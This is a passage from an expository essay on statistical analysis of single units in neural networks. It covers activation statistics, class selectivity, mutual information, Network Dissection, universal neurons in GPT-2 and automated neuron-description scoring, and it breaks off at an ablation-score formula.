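# Statistical analysis of single units in neural networks, and how to validate it

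## What is a unit, and what would it mean to understand one?

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that encode an image or a piece of text, multiplies and adds them in a series of layers, and outputs numbers that encode an answer. The multipliers are the network's weights. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of them until the answers are good, but it doesn't show how the finished calculation works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. One of its oldest methods is to pick out a unit, which is a single number in the middle of the calculation, record it over many inputs, and work out what it represents.

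*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the machine instructions, and the units correspond roughly to the registers that hold the program's variables. A programmer would start by naming the variables, but some names could be wrong, and even a correct list of names would not explain how the program works.

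### Kinds of unit

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a small case in which the previous layer holds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

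ReLU(0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = ReLU(0.666) = 0.666

Another neuron in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so ReLU returns zero. ReLU's output is the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation on that input is high. Without the nonlinearity, any stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs.

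Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces a map, usually called a channel, with one value per position. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole channel a neuron, while others use that word for a single position in it. An analyst can take the channel's maximum or average to get one number per image, or treat each position as a separate input if location matters.

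Large language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) and update the lists in two alternating steps. The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's list separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the numbers in the list, applies a nonlinearity to each sum, multiplies each result by a second set of weights, and adds the products back to the list. Each of those sums, together with its nonlinearity, is an MLP neuron. A neuron has input weights and output weights, and its value, or activation, is computed anew at every token. The activation also depends on earlier text, because attention has already added information from that text to the token's list. Many recent models use a gated MLP, where a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums,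 one of them passed through the nonlinearity. That product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and some analysts describe each sign, or pole, separately.

Neurons are not ideal units, because some respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows that one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and not for some subtle property that these share.

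Superposition is the popular but still disputed hypothesis that polysemantic neurons arise because a network stores more features than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a direction, meaning a particular mix of activity across many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

If that is right, a better unit than the neuron would be the direction, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions. It is a second, smaller network of two layers, which researchers train on the recorded activations of one layer of the first. In the standard version an encoder turns the layer's activations x into a much longer list f, and a decoder rebuilds x from f:

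f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training penalises both the gap between x and x̂ and activity in f, so the SAE rewrites each x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each entry of f is an SAE feature. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features.

These units work in very different ways, and the original network does not compute SAE features at all. Statistically they are alike because each maps an input to a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) therefore counts any scalar function of the network's input as a unit. This definition includes an arbitrary direction in a layer but excludes an attention head, whose output is a list of numbers. It also includes quantities that play no part in what the network does.

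### The activation vector

A probing dataset is the collection of inputs on which an analyst records a unit. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and the unit computes the function f, then the unit's activation vector is the list of its values on them:

a = (f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(xₙ))

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that fires only for pets and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit's activations might be (3.1, 2.4, 2.8, 0.1, 0, 0), which become (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) with a cut-off between high and low. A human or a model then makes a vector for each concept by marking the pictures that contain it. "Dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), "animal" is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and "pet" is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which matches the unit's vector exactly.

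Much of the field depends on comparing two such lists. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 published methods for checking a verbal description of a unit all fit this scheme. Some of the methods use human raters and some use language models.

The scheme also shows how the choice of pictures limits the analysis. "Pet" and "domesticated mammal" have identical vectors on these six pictures, so no statistic can separate them. Adding a picture of a goldfish, which is a pet but not a mammal, would make their vectors differ.

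### From brain cells to artificial neurons

Neuroscientists studied living cells this way long before anyone applied the method to software. The experimenter places an electrode near a cell, presents a series of stimuli and counts the electrical spikes. A plot of the spike rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, is a tuning curve, and its peak marks the cell's preferred stimulus. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel discovered that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in one small region of the visual field. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes this as perhaps the most famous result of this kind. Later work found cells further along the visual pathway whose preferred stimuli are larger and more complicated.

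Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) described the best-known cells in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, they showed about 94 pictures to find which ones drove which cells. In a second, they showed several different views of the people and things in the pictures that had driven a cell. Of 993 units (in neurophysiology, a signal from one cell or from a few that the electrode cannot tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. Among 87 images, one unit fired for all seven that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was almost silent for the rest. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, for a drawing of her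 and for her written name.

It is tempting to conclude that the brain keeps one cell per person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues reject that reading, and I think their reasons carry over to any probing dataset.<br>

Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects. The sessions lasted about half an hour, long enough to test only a tiny part of what a person can recognise. If a cell responded to only one person among all the people and things a patient knows, a set of about ninety pictures would hardly ever include that person. Finding a match so quickly suggests that each cell also responds to other things the patient was not shown. Feucht and Bau report that Gabriel Kreiman, a co-author of the study, has since come to doubt this line of work. Neuroscientists still consider both extremes. Cao and colleagues (2025) contrast a model in which many cells each respond to visual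 features that many faces share with one in which a few highly selective cells each represent an identity.

Researchers on artificial networks adopted the methods of neuroscience and, to some extent, its conclusions. Feucht and Bau trace one technique to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed computing the input that activates a neuron most strongly. Gabriel Goh and colleagues later presented a "Spider-Man" neuron as a counterpart of the Halle Berry cell. They found it in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Feucht finds the comparison a little odd, since CLIP's training forces it to connect pictures with words.

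Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains, though. Barrett and colleagues point out that an analyst can record all units at once for any stimulus, read every weight, and silence any unit precisely. Voss and colleagues note that even a full map of a brain's connections would show only which weights are not zero.

### Four kinds of claim

With that much access, a researcher can make at least four different claims about a unit:

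1. Its activation correlates with something in the input.
2. Something in the input makes it fire.
3. Altering it changes something in the network's output.
4. It carries out a particular step of an algorithm, through its incoming and outgoing weights.

Only the fourth amounts to mechanistic understanding. The others can all be true of a unit while the algorithm stays unknown.

Measuring correlation requires only the activation vector. The usual evidence is a unit's top-activating examples, the inputs in the probing dataset on which its activation is highest. Sharkey and colleagues object that these give only correlational explanations, and cite image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. If a unit in such a model fired for fingers, its top-activating examples would be full of fish, and "fish" would look like a good description.

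To find out what makes the unit fire, the analyst has to change the input, for example by removing the fingers but keeping the fish, and record the activation again. Olah and colleagues tested a family of InceptionV1 units that they call curve detectors in this way. They drew artificial curves of varying angle and curvature, and each unit fired only near its expected angle. When they rotated photographs that had excited one unit, its activation fell and that of the unit for the next angle rose. These tests measure a tuning curve, as in neuroscience, and rule out many accidental correlations.

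A unit's activations don't show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is how it transforms inputs, and its projective field is how it influences later processing. Activations reflect only the receptive field. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

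The standard test of a unit's influence is ablation, which means setting the unit to zero, or to its average value, and measuring how the output changes. Patching is a less disruptive variant that replaces an activation with its value from another input. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched component matters to the difference between the prompts. The experiment cannot identify components that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

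An effect of this sort doesn't show what the unit does. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' song, while permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the size of the effect was a poor guide to what the region itself did. In language models, ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes partly compensate when researchers ablate an attention head.

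To determine which step a unit performs, the analyst also needs to know its connections to other units. For example, a unit that fires for cars might combine windows above with wheels below, or it might respond to asphalt. On a probing dataset of street photographs, these two kinds of unit could have nearly the same activation vector, and even the same effect on the answer "car", but their incoming weights would differ. Voss and colleagues examined the incoming weights of a car neuron and found that it responds broadly to window features above wheel features. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation, and a unit's role is its place in a circuit.

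The curve detectors come closest to the full case. Olah and colleagues list seven arguments for them, and three rest on circuits: the incoming weights implement a recognisable curve-detection algorithm, the units that receive their output detect shapes that plausibly involve curves (such as circles and spirals), and hand-set weights built on the same idea behave much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) carries out that last test and finds that the hand-set neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of curve sizes and angles. None of the seven arguments involves silencing a curve detector and measuring the network's answers, and that ablation is still needed even with a good account of the unit's role.

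Published claims about units often go further than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that the activations are the refusal mechanism. Similarly, a description may correctly predict which new text activates an SAE feature, but that is not evidence of the feature's causal role.

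Some researchers would settle for less than the fourth claim. Joshi and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" school that works towards measurable proxies and does not insist on explaining behaviour by internal mechanisms. That is reasonable for an engineer with a specific problem, but Sharkey and colleagues set the field a different aim, which is to know the mechanisms well enough to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs, including ones not in any probing dataset.

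Weights can also be misleading. To relate units several layers apart, analysts often multiply the intervening weights together and ignore the nonlinearities. Voss and colleagues tried this on boundary detectors, units that fire where fine texture meets smooth background, whichever side the texture is on. Earlier texture units excite these detectors in one arrangement and inhibit them in the other, so the multiplied weights cancel and the units appear unconnected. Analysts also tend to look only at the largest weights, because there are too many small ones to inspect, and Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small ones matter.

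## What can be measured about a single unit?

The distribution of values in a unit's activation vector shows how often the unit fires and how far its strongest responses stand out from the rest. An analyst can measure both without inspecting or labeling any inputs, so it is practical to do this for every unit in a network.

### The shape of the activations

A unit's firing frequency is the share of inputs on which its activation exceeds a cut-off, usually zero. Researchers call a unit sparse if it rarely fires. Two other statistics describe the shape of the distribution. If μ is the mean activation, σ is the standard deviation and E is an average over the probing dataset, then:

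skew = E[(a − μ)³] / σ³

kurtosis = E[(a − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Skew is zero for a symmetrical distribution and positive for one with a long tail of high values. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A unit whose activation is 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the others has a skew of about 9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured these statistics for every neuron in three small language models over 100 million tokens, using each neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity. Most neurons had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. The exceptions included a small group of neurons that recur across training runs (discussed below). Their sums were usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one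 rare thing.

High skew and kurtosis don't prove that a unit responds to a single concept. A unit that fires on one input in a hundred has the same skew and kurtosis whether those inputs are all butterflies or half butterflies and half buses. Both statistics also depend on the probing dataset, so a neuron that responds to French text will fire rarely on English web pages and often on a French newspaper. A bell-shaped activation distribution doesn't mean that a neuron is useless, since a sum of many small unrelated contributions tends to have that shape too.

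### The class selectivity index

To find out what a unit responds to, the analyst needs labels. The most common statistic for labelled classes is an index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. They average the unit's activation within each class, take the highest of these class means (μ_max) and compare it with the mean across all the other classes (μ_rest):

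selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

If the highest class mean is 0.9 and the others average 0.1, the index is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activity in every class and 1 for a unit that is active in only one class.

High values of the index are easy to misread. For example, a unit might have an activation of 1 on every input from ten of 1,000 classes and 0 on all other inputs. Its highest class mean is 1. Nine of the other 999 classes also have a mean of 1, so μ_rest is 9/999, or about 0.009. The index is then 0.991 / 1.009, or about 0.98, which is close to the maximum of 1. But if all classes are equally common, someone who sees the unit fire has only a one in ten chance of guessing the class.

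Real units behave like this. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) computed the index for thousands of units in AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. In one late layer, the index averaged 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most.

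Because the index uses only averages, it also doesn't measure how activations vary within a class. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds to only one image in a class and to no images outside it, and its index is 1, the maximum. They also constructed a unit that responds strongly to every image, but slightly more strongly to every member of one class. That unit separates the class perfectly, yet its index is 0.06. The highest-scoring hidden unit in AlexNet had an index of 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 top-activating examples came from the class for which it got that score.

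The formula can also give scores outside the range when a unit's activations can be negative, as they can be in most language models. If a unit's two class means are 0.2 and −0.1, its score is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. *Feature contamination* (2024) avoids this by using absolute values in the denominator. It also compares the highest class mean with the mean of all classes, instead of the mean of the remaining ones, which gives 0.6 in the same example. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) keeps the original comparison and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never fires. The constant hardly affects the score, but the other changes do, so readers should check the formulas before comparing selectivity scores across papers.

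A more direct approach is to treat the unit as a detector and count its mistakes. Monarch butterflies make up 59 of the 60 examples that most activate unit 1199 in AlexNet's sixth layer, and the unit has an index of 0.92. But Gale and colleagues' probing dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs, so 1,182 were outside the top 60, and 72 of those did not activate the unit at all. To find the activation cut-off that best separates Monarchs from other pictures, they scored each cut-off by its recall (the share of Monarchs above it) plus its specificity (the share of other pictures below it) minus one. The best cut-off scored 0.82, yet more than 99% of the pictures above it were not Monarchs.

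The 99% is high largely because Monarchs are rare among the pictures. A score of 0.82 implies that at most 18% of the other pictures were above the cut-off, but there were about 720,000 other pictures, so even a modest fraction of them far outnumbers the 1,241 Monarchs. The unit does separate Monarchs from most other pictures, but its firing is poor evidence that any particular picture shows one. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes. That seems right, and it is a much weaker claim than calling the unit a "Monarch detector".

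### Mutual information

Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class would have a low selectivity index. Mutual information is a measure without that bias. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the class once the activation is known:

I(class; activation) = H(class) − H(class | activation)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. With 1,000 equally common classes, H(class) is log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. If a unit fires for exactly half the classes, knowing whether it fired leaves 500 candidates, or 8.97 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for an on-off unit. The unit's selectivity index, however, is only 0.33.

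| Classes for which the unit fires, out of 1,000 | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.081 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The two measures rank these units in opposite orders. They also gave opposite results when Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's activity during training. Units trained with it had much lower class selectivity but higher mutual information. An analyst who measured only selectivity might have concluded that batch normalisation makes units less informative.

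Mutual information doesn't show which classes a unit distinguishes. A unit that fires for all classes but one gets the same 0.011 bits as a unit that fires for only one. For real-valued activations, the analyst also has to estimate the probabilities, often by sorting activations into bins, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result. Mutual information is most useful when the analyst doesn't know what form the relationship will take. Gurnee and colleagues used it to find neurons whose activation depends on a token's position in the text. Some of these neurons have wavy or irregular activation patterns that a comparison of two averages could miss.

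### Network Dissection

Class labels apply to a whole picture, but a convolutional unit has a value at every position. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a method that makes use of the positions. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each unit, the method then works as follows:

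1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the cut-off that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it is above the cut-off.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
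5. Assign the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

A unit that just reaches the IoU cut-off of 0.04 can be a poor detector by ordinary standards and still overlap a concept far more than expected by chance. Suppose that a concept covers 1% of all pixels and the unit's marked region covers 0.5%. At an IoU of 0.04, about 12% of the marked region lies on the concept, and the region covers about 6% of the concept's pixels. This is about twelve times the overlap expected by chance. Because the marked region is half the size of the concept, even a unit whose marked region lay entirely on the concept would reach an IoU of only 0.5. Bau and colleagues (2017) report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but not which networks have more of them.

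In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in a layer, not the units that pass. They studied VGG-16, a larger classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They marked the top 1% of positions for each unit and used a second network to label the pixels. In the last convolutional layer, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Each unit gets only one concept, so at least 93 of the layer's 512 units must have passed. Two layers earlier, units matched 28 kinds of object, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so at least 70 units must have passed. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, concept detectors were most numerous in the middle layers instead. Its fifth layer had 19 units that matched objects, 41 that matched parts, one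 that matched a material and six that matched colours.

For AlexNet, the best layer-by-layer figures come from human raters. They looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and judged whether a description written by other people was valid. For the units with a valid description, raters also judged the concept that Network Dissection had assigned:

| AlexNet layer (trained on scenes) | Units with a valid human description | Network Dissection's concept fits |
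|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% |

In the fifth layer, the automatically assigned concept was a good one for about 138 of 256 units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks the first column down by type. Colours and textures make up 55 of the 57 units in layer 1, and objects make up 114 of the 194 in layer 5. Raters and the method sometimes disagreed. For one unit in layer 4, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the algorithm chose "crosswalk". If the true concept is missing from Broden, the method can only choose a similar one or reject the unit. A later section covers how to score free-form descriptions.

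Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether units match concepts simply because Broden has so many concepts (1,197). They rotated the fifth layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones but the layer as a whole held exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training produces the match between concepts and individual units, but it doesn't show that a network needs the match to work. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated and unrotated activations and got accuracies of 51.7% and 51.9% respectively. Batch normalisation also sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly from 50.0% to 50.5%.

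The detectors are less impressive on new pictures. Bau and colleagues (2020) found an aeroplane unit with an IoU of 0.09 in a VGG-16 trained without aeroplane labels. On another dataset, it separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally. Gale and colleagues tested 49 units from three networks that had passed as bus detectors. On 100,000 pictures, 300 of which showed buses, none of these units had more than 58 buses among its 100 top-activating examples. The unit with the highest IoU for buses in one of the networks had none, even though its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other pictures. These units respond to something that buses have. Only 0.3% of the pictures showed buses, so 58 out of 100 is a very strong association, but the units are less reliable than the name "bus detector" suggests.

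### Statistics from weights alone

All of these numbers depend on a probing dataset, but statistics of a unit's weights can be computed without one. Weight statistics also provide information about how the unit affects the rest of the network.

Since an MLP neuron reads from and writes to the same list of numbers, its input weights w_in and output weights w_out have the same length, and one can calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

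cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| |w_out|)

If the cosine between a neuron's input and output weights is +1, the neuron adds more of the pattern that made it fire. At −1 it subtracts that pattern, and near 0 it writes something unrelated. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the cosine rarely went beyond ±0.8. Almost all neurons with very high firing rates had input and output weights in nearly opposite directions, and most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this result under "additional mysteries" and say that they do not fully understand it. The neurons might clean up or rescale the vector they read from and write to, but the cosine alone doesn't show their purpose.

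The second weight statistic concerns the model's output. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, which turns the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by a neuron's output weights gives one number per token, an estimate of how much the neuron's firing directly raises or lowers that token's score. Skew and kurtosis are useful again here, this time for the distribution over the vocabulary:

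- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few related tokens and leaves most others alone, so kurtosis is high and skew is positive. One neuron in GPT-2 medium does this for numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few related tokens, so kurtosis is high and skew is negative. One example lowers all tokens that contain an opening bracket.
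- A partition neuron raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest, so the variance is high. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not.

Prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, but in the last few layers suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five GPT-2 medium models they examined, and a similar one in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights.

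Suppression neurons show why activations can mislead. The direct effect of a year-suppressing neuron is to make years less likely, but it fires far more often when the next token is a year. Its activation vector alone would therefore suggest that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many imperfect signals for and against a year. This would explain why the model has both neurons that promote and neurons that suppress the same tokens, though the researchers haven't tested the explanation directly.

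A neuron's weights can also be misleading. One neuron in the final layer of GPT-2 medium had unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. It affects the scores indirectly, because it increases the spread of the model's internal values, and the model divides those values by their spread just before the unembedding. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher values, the scores moved closer together and the model's predictions became less certain, while the ranking of tokens hardly changed. A neuron in the layer before, with output weights in nearly the opposite direction, made the predictions more certain. This account may be incomplete, because in some cases a higher activation of the first neuron reduced uncertainty.

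The token statistic also covers only the direct route from the neuron to the output. In the last layer, that route carries nearly all of the neuron's effect. For a neuron in an early layer, most of the effect may go through later layers, and multiplying weights across those layers ignores their nonlinearities, a problem Voss and colleagues found in image models.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

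A training run starts from random weights, so a neuron with a striking activation pattern could be an accident of one run. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this using five GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed.

For every neuron in one model, they computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in another model, over the same 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. A maximum over so many candidates will be fairly high even if there is no real counterpart. They therefore subtracted a baseline, which is the highest correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and averaged the difference over the four other models:

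excess correlation = average over models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" calls a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, but acknowledges that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one other model generally had a good match in all of them, usually at a similar depth.

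Universal neurons tend to have large weights. During training these models paid a penalty for large weights, so this suggests that the neurons are useful. They also fire rarely, with the high skew and kurtosis described above. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test takes a yes-or-no property of tokens, such as "contains a digit", and computes how much of the variance in a neuron's activation it accounts for. They sorted the neurons into a few families:

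- Unigram neurons fire for one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. A subgroup responds to single letters and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter, and there was a universal neuron of this type for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons fire according to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common in layers 4 to 6.
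- Position neurons depend on how far into the text the token is.
- Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals, verb forms and the like.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics or contexts, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or text that isn't in English.

Many universal neurons also had near-duplicates within the same model. GPT-2 medium, for example, had 105 neurons that marked the beginning of the text. Few of these duplicates had nearly identical weights, so some may respond similarly to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

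Recurrence shows little more than that a neuron is not an accident of a single seed. All five models learned from the same text, so a quirk of that text would also recur. A low score is ambiguous because another model might represent the same thing as a mixture of neurons, in which case no single neuron would match. Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of universal neurons as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most network behaviours. A later section covers this dispute.

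The shares themselves are now mostly of historical interest, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and lacks the gated MLP of many recent models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeats the analysis on the same architecture with five newly trained models, and also tracks the neurons during training. Universal neurons appear early and become steadily more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them makes the model's predictions significantly worse, which suggests that the model uses them, and those in the first layer have a disproportionate effect. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that larger models might have a smaller share of universal neurons, but their results don't settle it.

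### Part-of-speech neurons in Llama 3

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler, 2025) combines several kinds of measurement to look for neurons in Llama-3-8B that are important for the grammatical category of the next word. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each.

They started with unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. To find fragments with a predictable continuation, they had another language model complete each one ten times and kept only those where the next word was always the same part of speech as in the original. The final set had 2,000 fragments that continue with a noun, 2,000 with a verb, 500 with an adjective and 300 with an adverb. They used half of the fragments to select neurons and the other half to test the selection.

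The selection relies on an attribution score, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to a prediction. The researchers raised the neuron's value from zero to its actual level in ten steps, and at each step calculated how sensitive the output probability was to a small change in that value. The score is the average sensitivity times the actual value. In Llama's gated neurons, which have two weighted sums, they applied this only to the sum that does not go through the nonlinearity. For each fragment, they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. For each grammatical category, they then kept the 100 neurons per layer that were in the top 5% most often. A chi-squared test removed neurons whose counts followed the mix of categories in the data, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

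A classifier could then predict the category of the next word from a list of which selected neurons had top scores on a new fragment. Its accuracy averaged 84% across layers and reached 91% with 97 neurons from the last layer. Always guessing "noun" would be right about 42% of the time. The classifier's inputs are attribution scores, although Saki Norouzi and colleagues describe this as prediction from activation patterns. The scores come from the sensitivity of the model's output, so they already contain information about the predicted word. The accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode grammar than it would be if the classifier had seen only the activations. A later section covers sparse probing, a separate technique that trains a classifier on the raw activations of a few neurons.

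The more interesting test is the ablation. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the selected neurons and checked how often the category of the predicted word changed, then did the same with an equal number of random neurons:

| Category of the original prediction | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
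| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

This supports the claim that altering these 5,228 neurons together changes the model's output on sentences of this kind. It doesn't establish the study's conclusion that they are specialised for grammar. The researchers chose them because they contribute a lot to predictions, and most random neurons contribute very little, so a large difference was likely even if the chosen neurons weren't specialised for grammar. Disabling thousands of important neurons might also damage the output in general, and a garbled prediction will often belong to a different category. A fairer comparison would disable neurons with equally high attribution scores that had failed the chi-squared test, and check whether the model could still choose a sensible word of the wrong category. The study also doesn't show how any individual neuron contributes. A neuron that matters for nouns might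 represent "a noun comes next", or it might just respond to the word "the".

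## How are units described in words, and how are the descriptions scored?

Network Dissection can only assign concepts already labelled in the probing dataset. Descriptions in ordinary words aren't limited to those concepts, and since 2023 language models have written them cheaply enough to cover every neuron in a network. Checking whether the descriptions are true has been much harder than writing them.

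### From examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. For each neuron, the method has five steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on a large collection of text and record the neuron's activation at every token.
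2. Pick out the excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations.
3. Show these top-activating examples to GPT-4, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give only the description and some new excerpts to another copy of GPT-4, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the description's score.

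Researchers call the model in step 3 the explainer and the model in step 4 the simulator. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the text consisted of 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, and that the explainer saw the top five. The simulator's prediction for a token is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each. If it gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each, the prediction is 7.

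If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the prediction and n is the number of tokens, then:

score = Σ(aᵢ − μ_a)(sᵢ − μ_s) / (n σ_a σ_s)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. A score of 1 means that the predictions are an increasing linear function of the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. For example, if the activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 0, then predictions of 0, 10, 2 and 0 score 0.98. Doubling every prediction wouldn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

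In step 4, Bills and colleagues used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Most neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts alone might contain no activity to predict. Several later systems also use this "top-and-random" sampling.

A stricter test is to put the predicted activations back into the network. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula for this ablation score:

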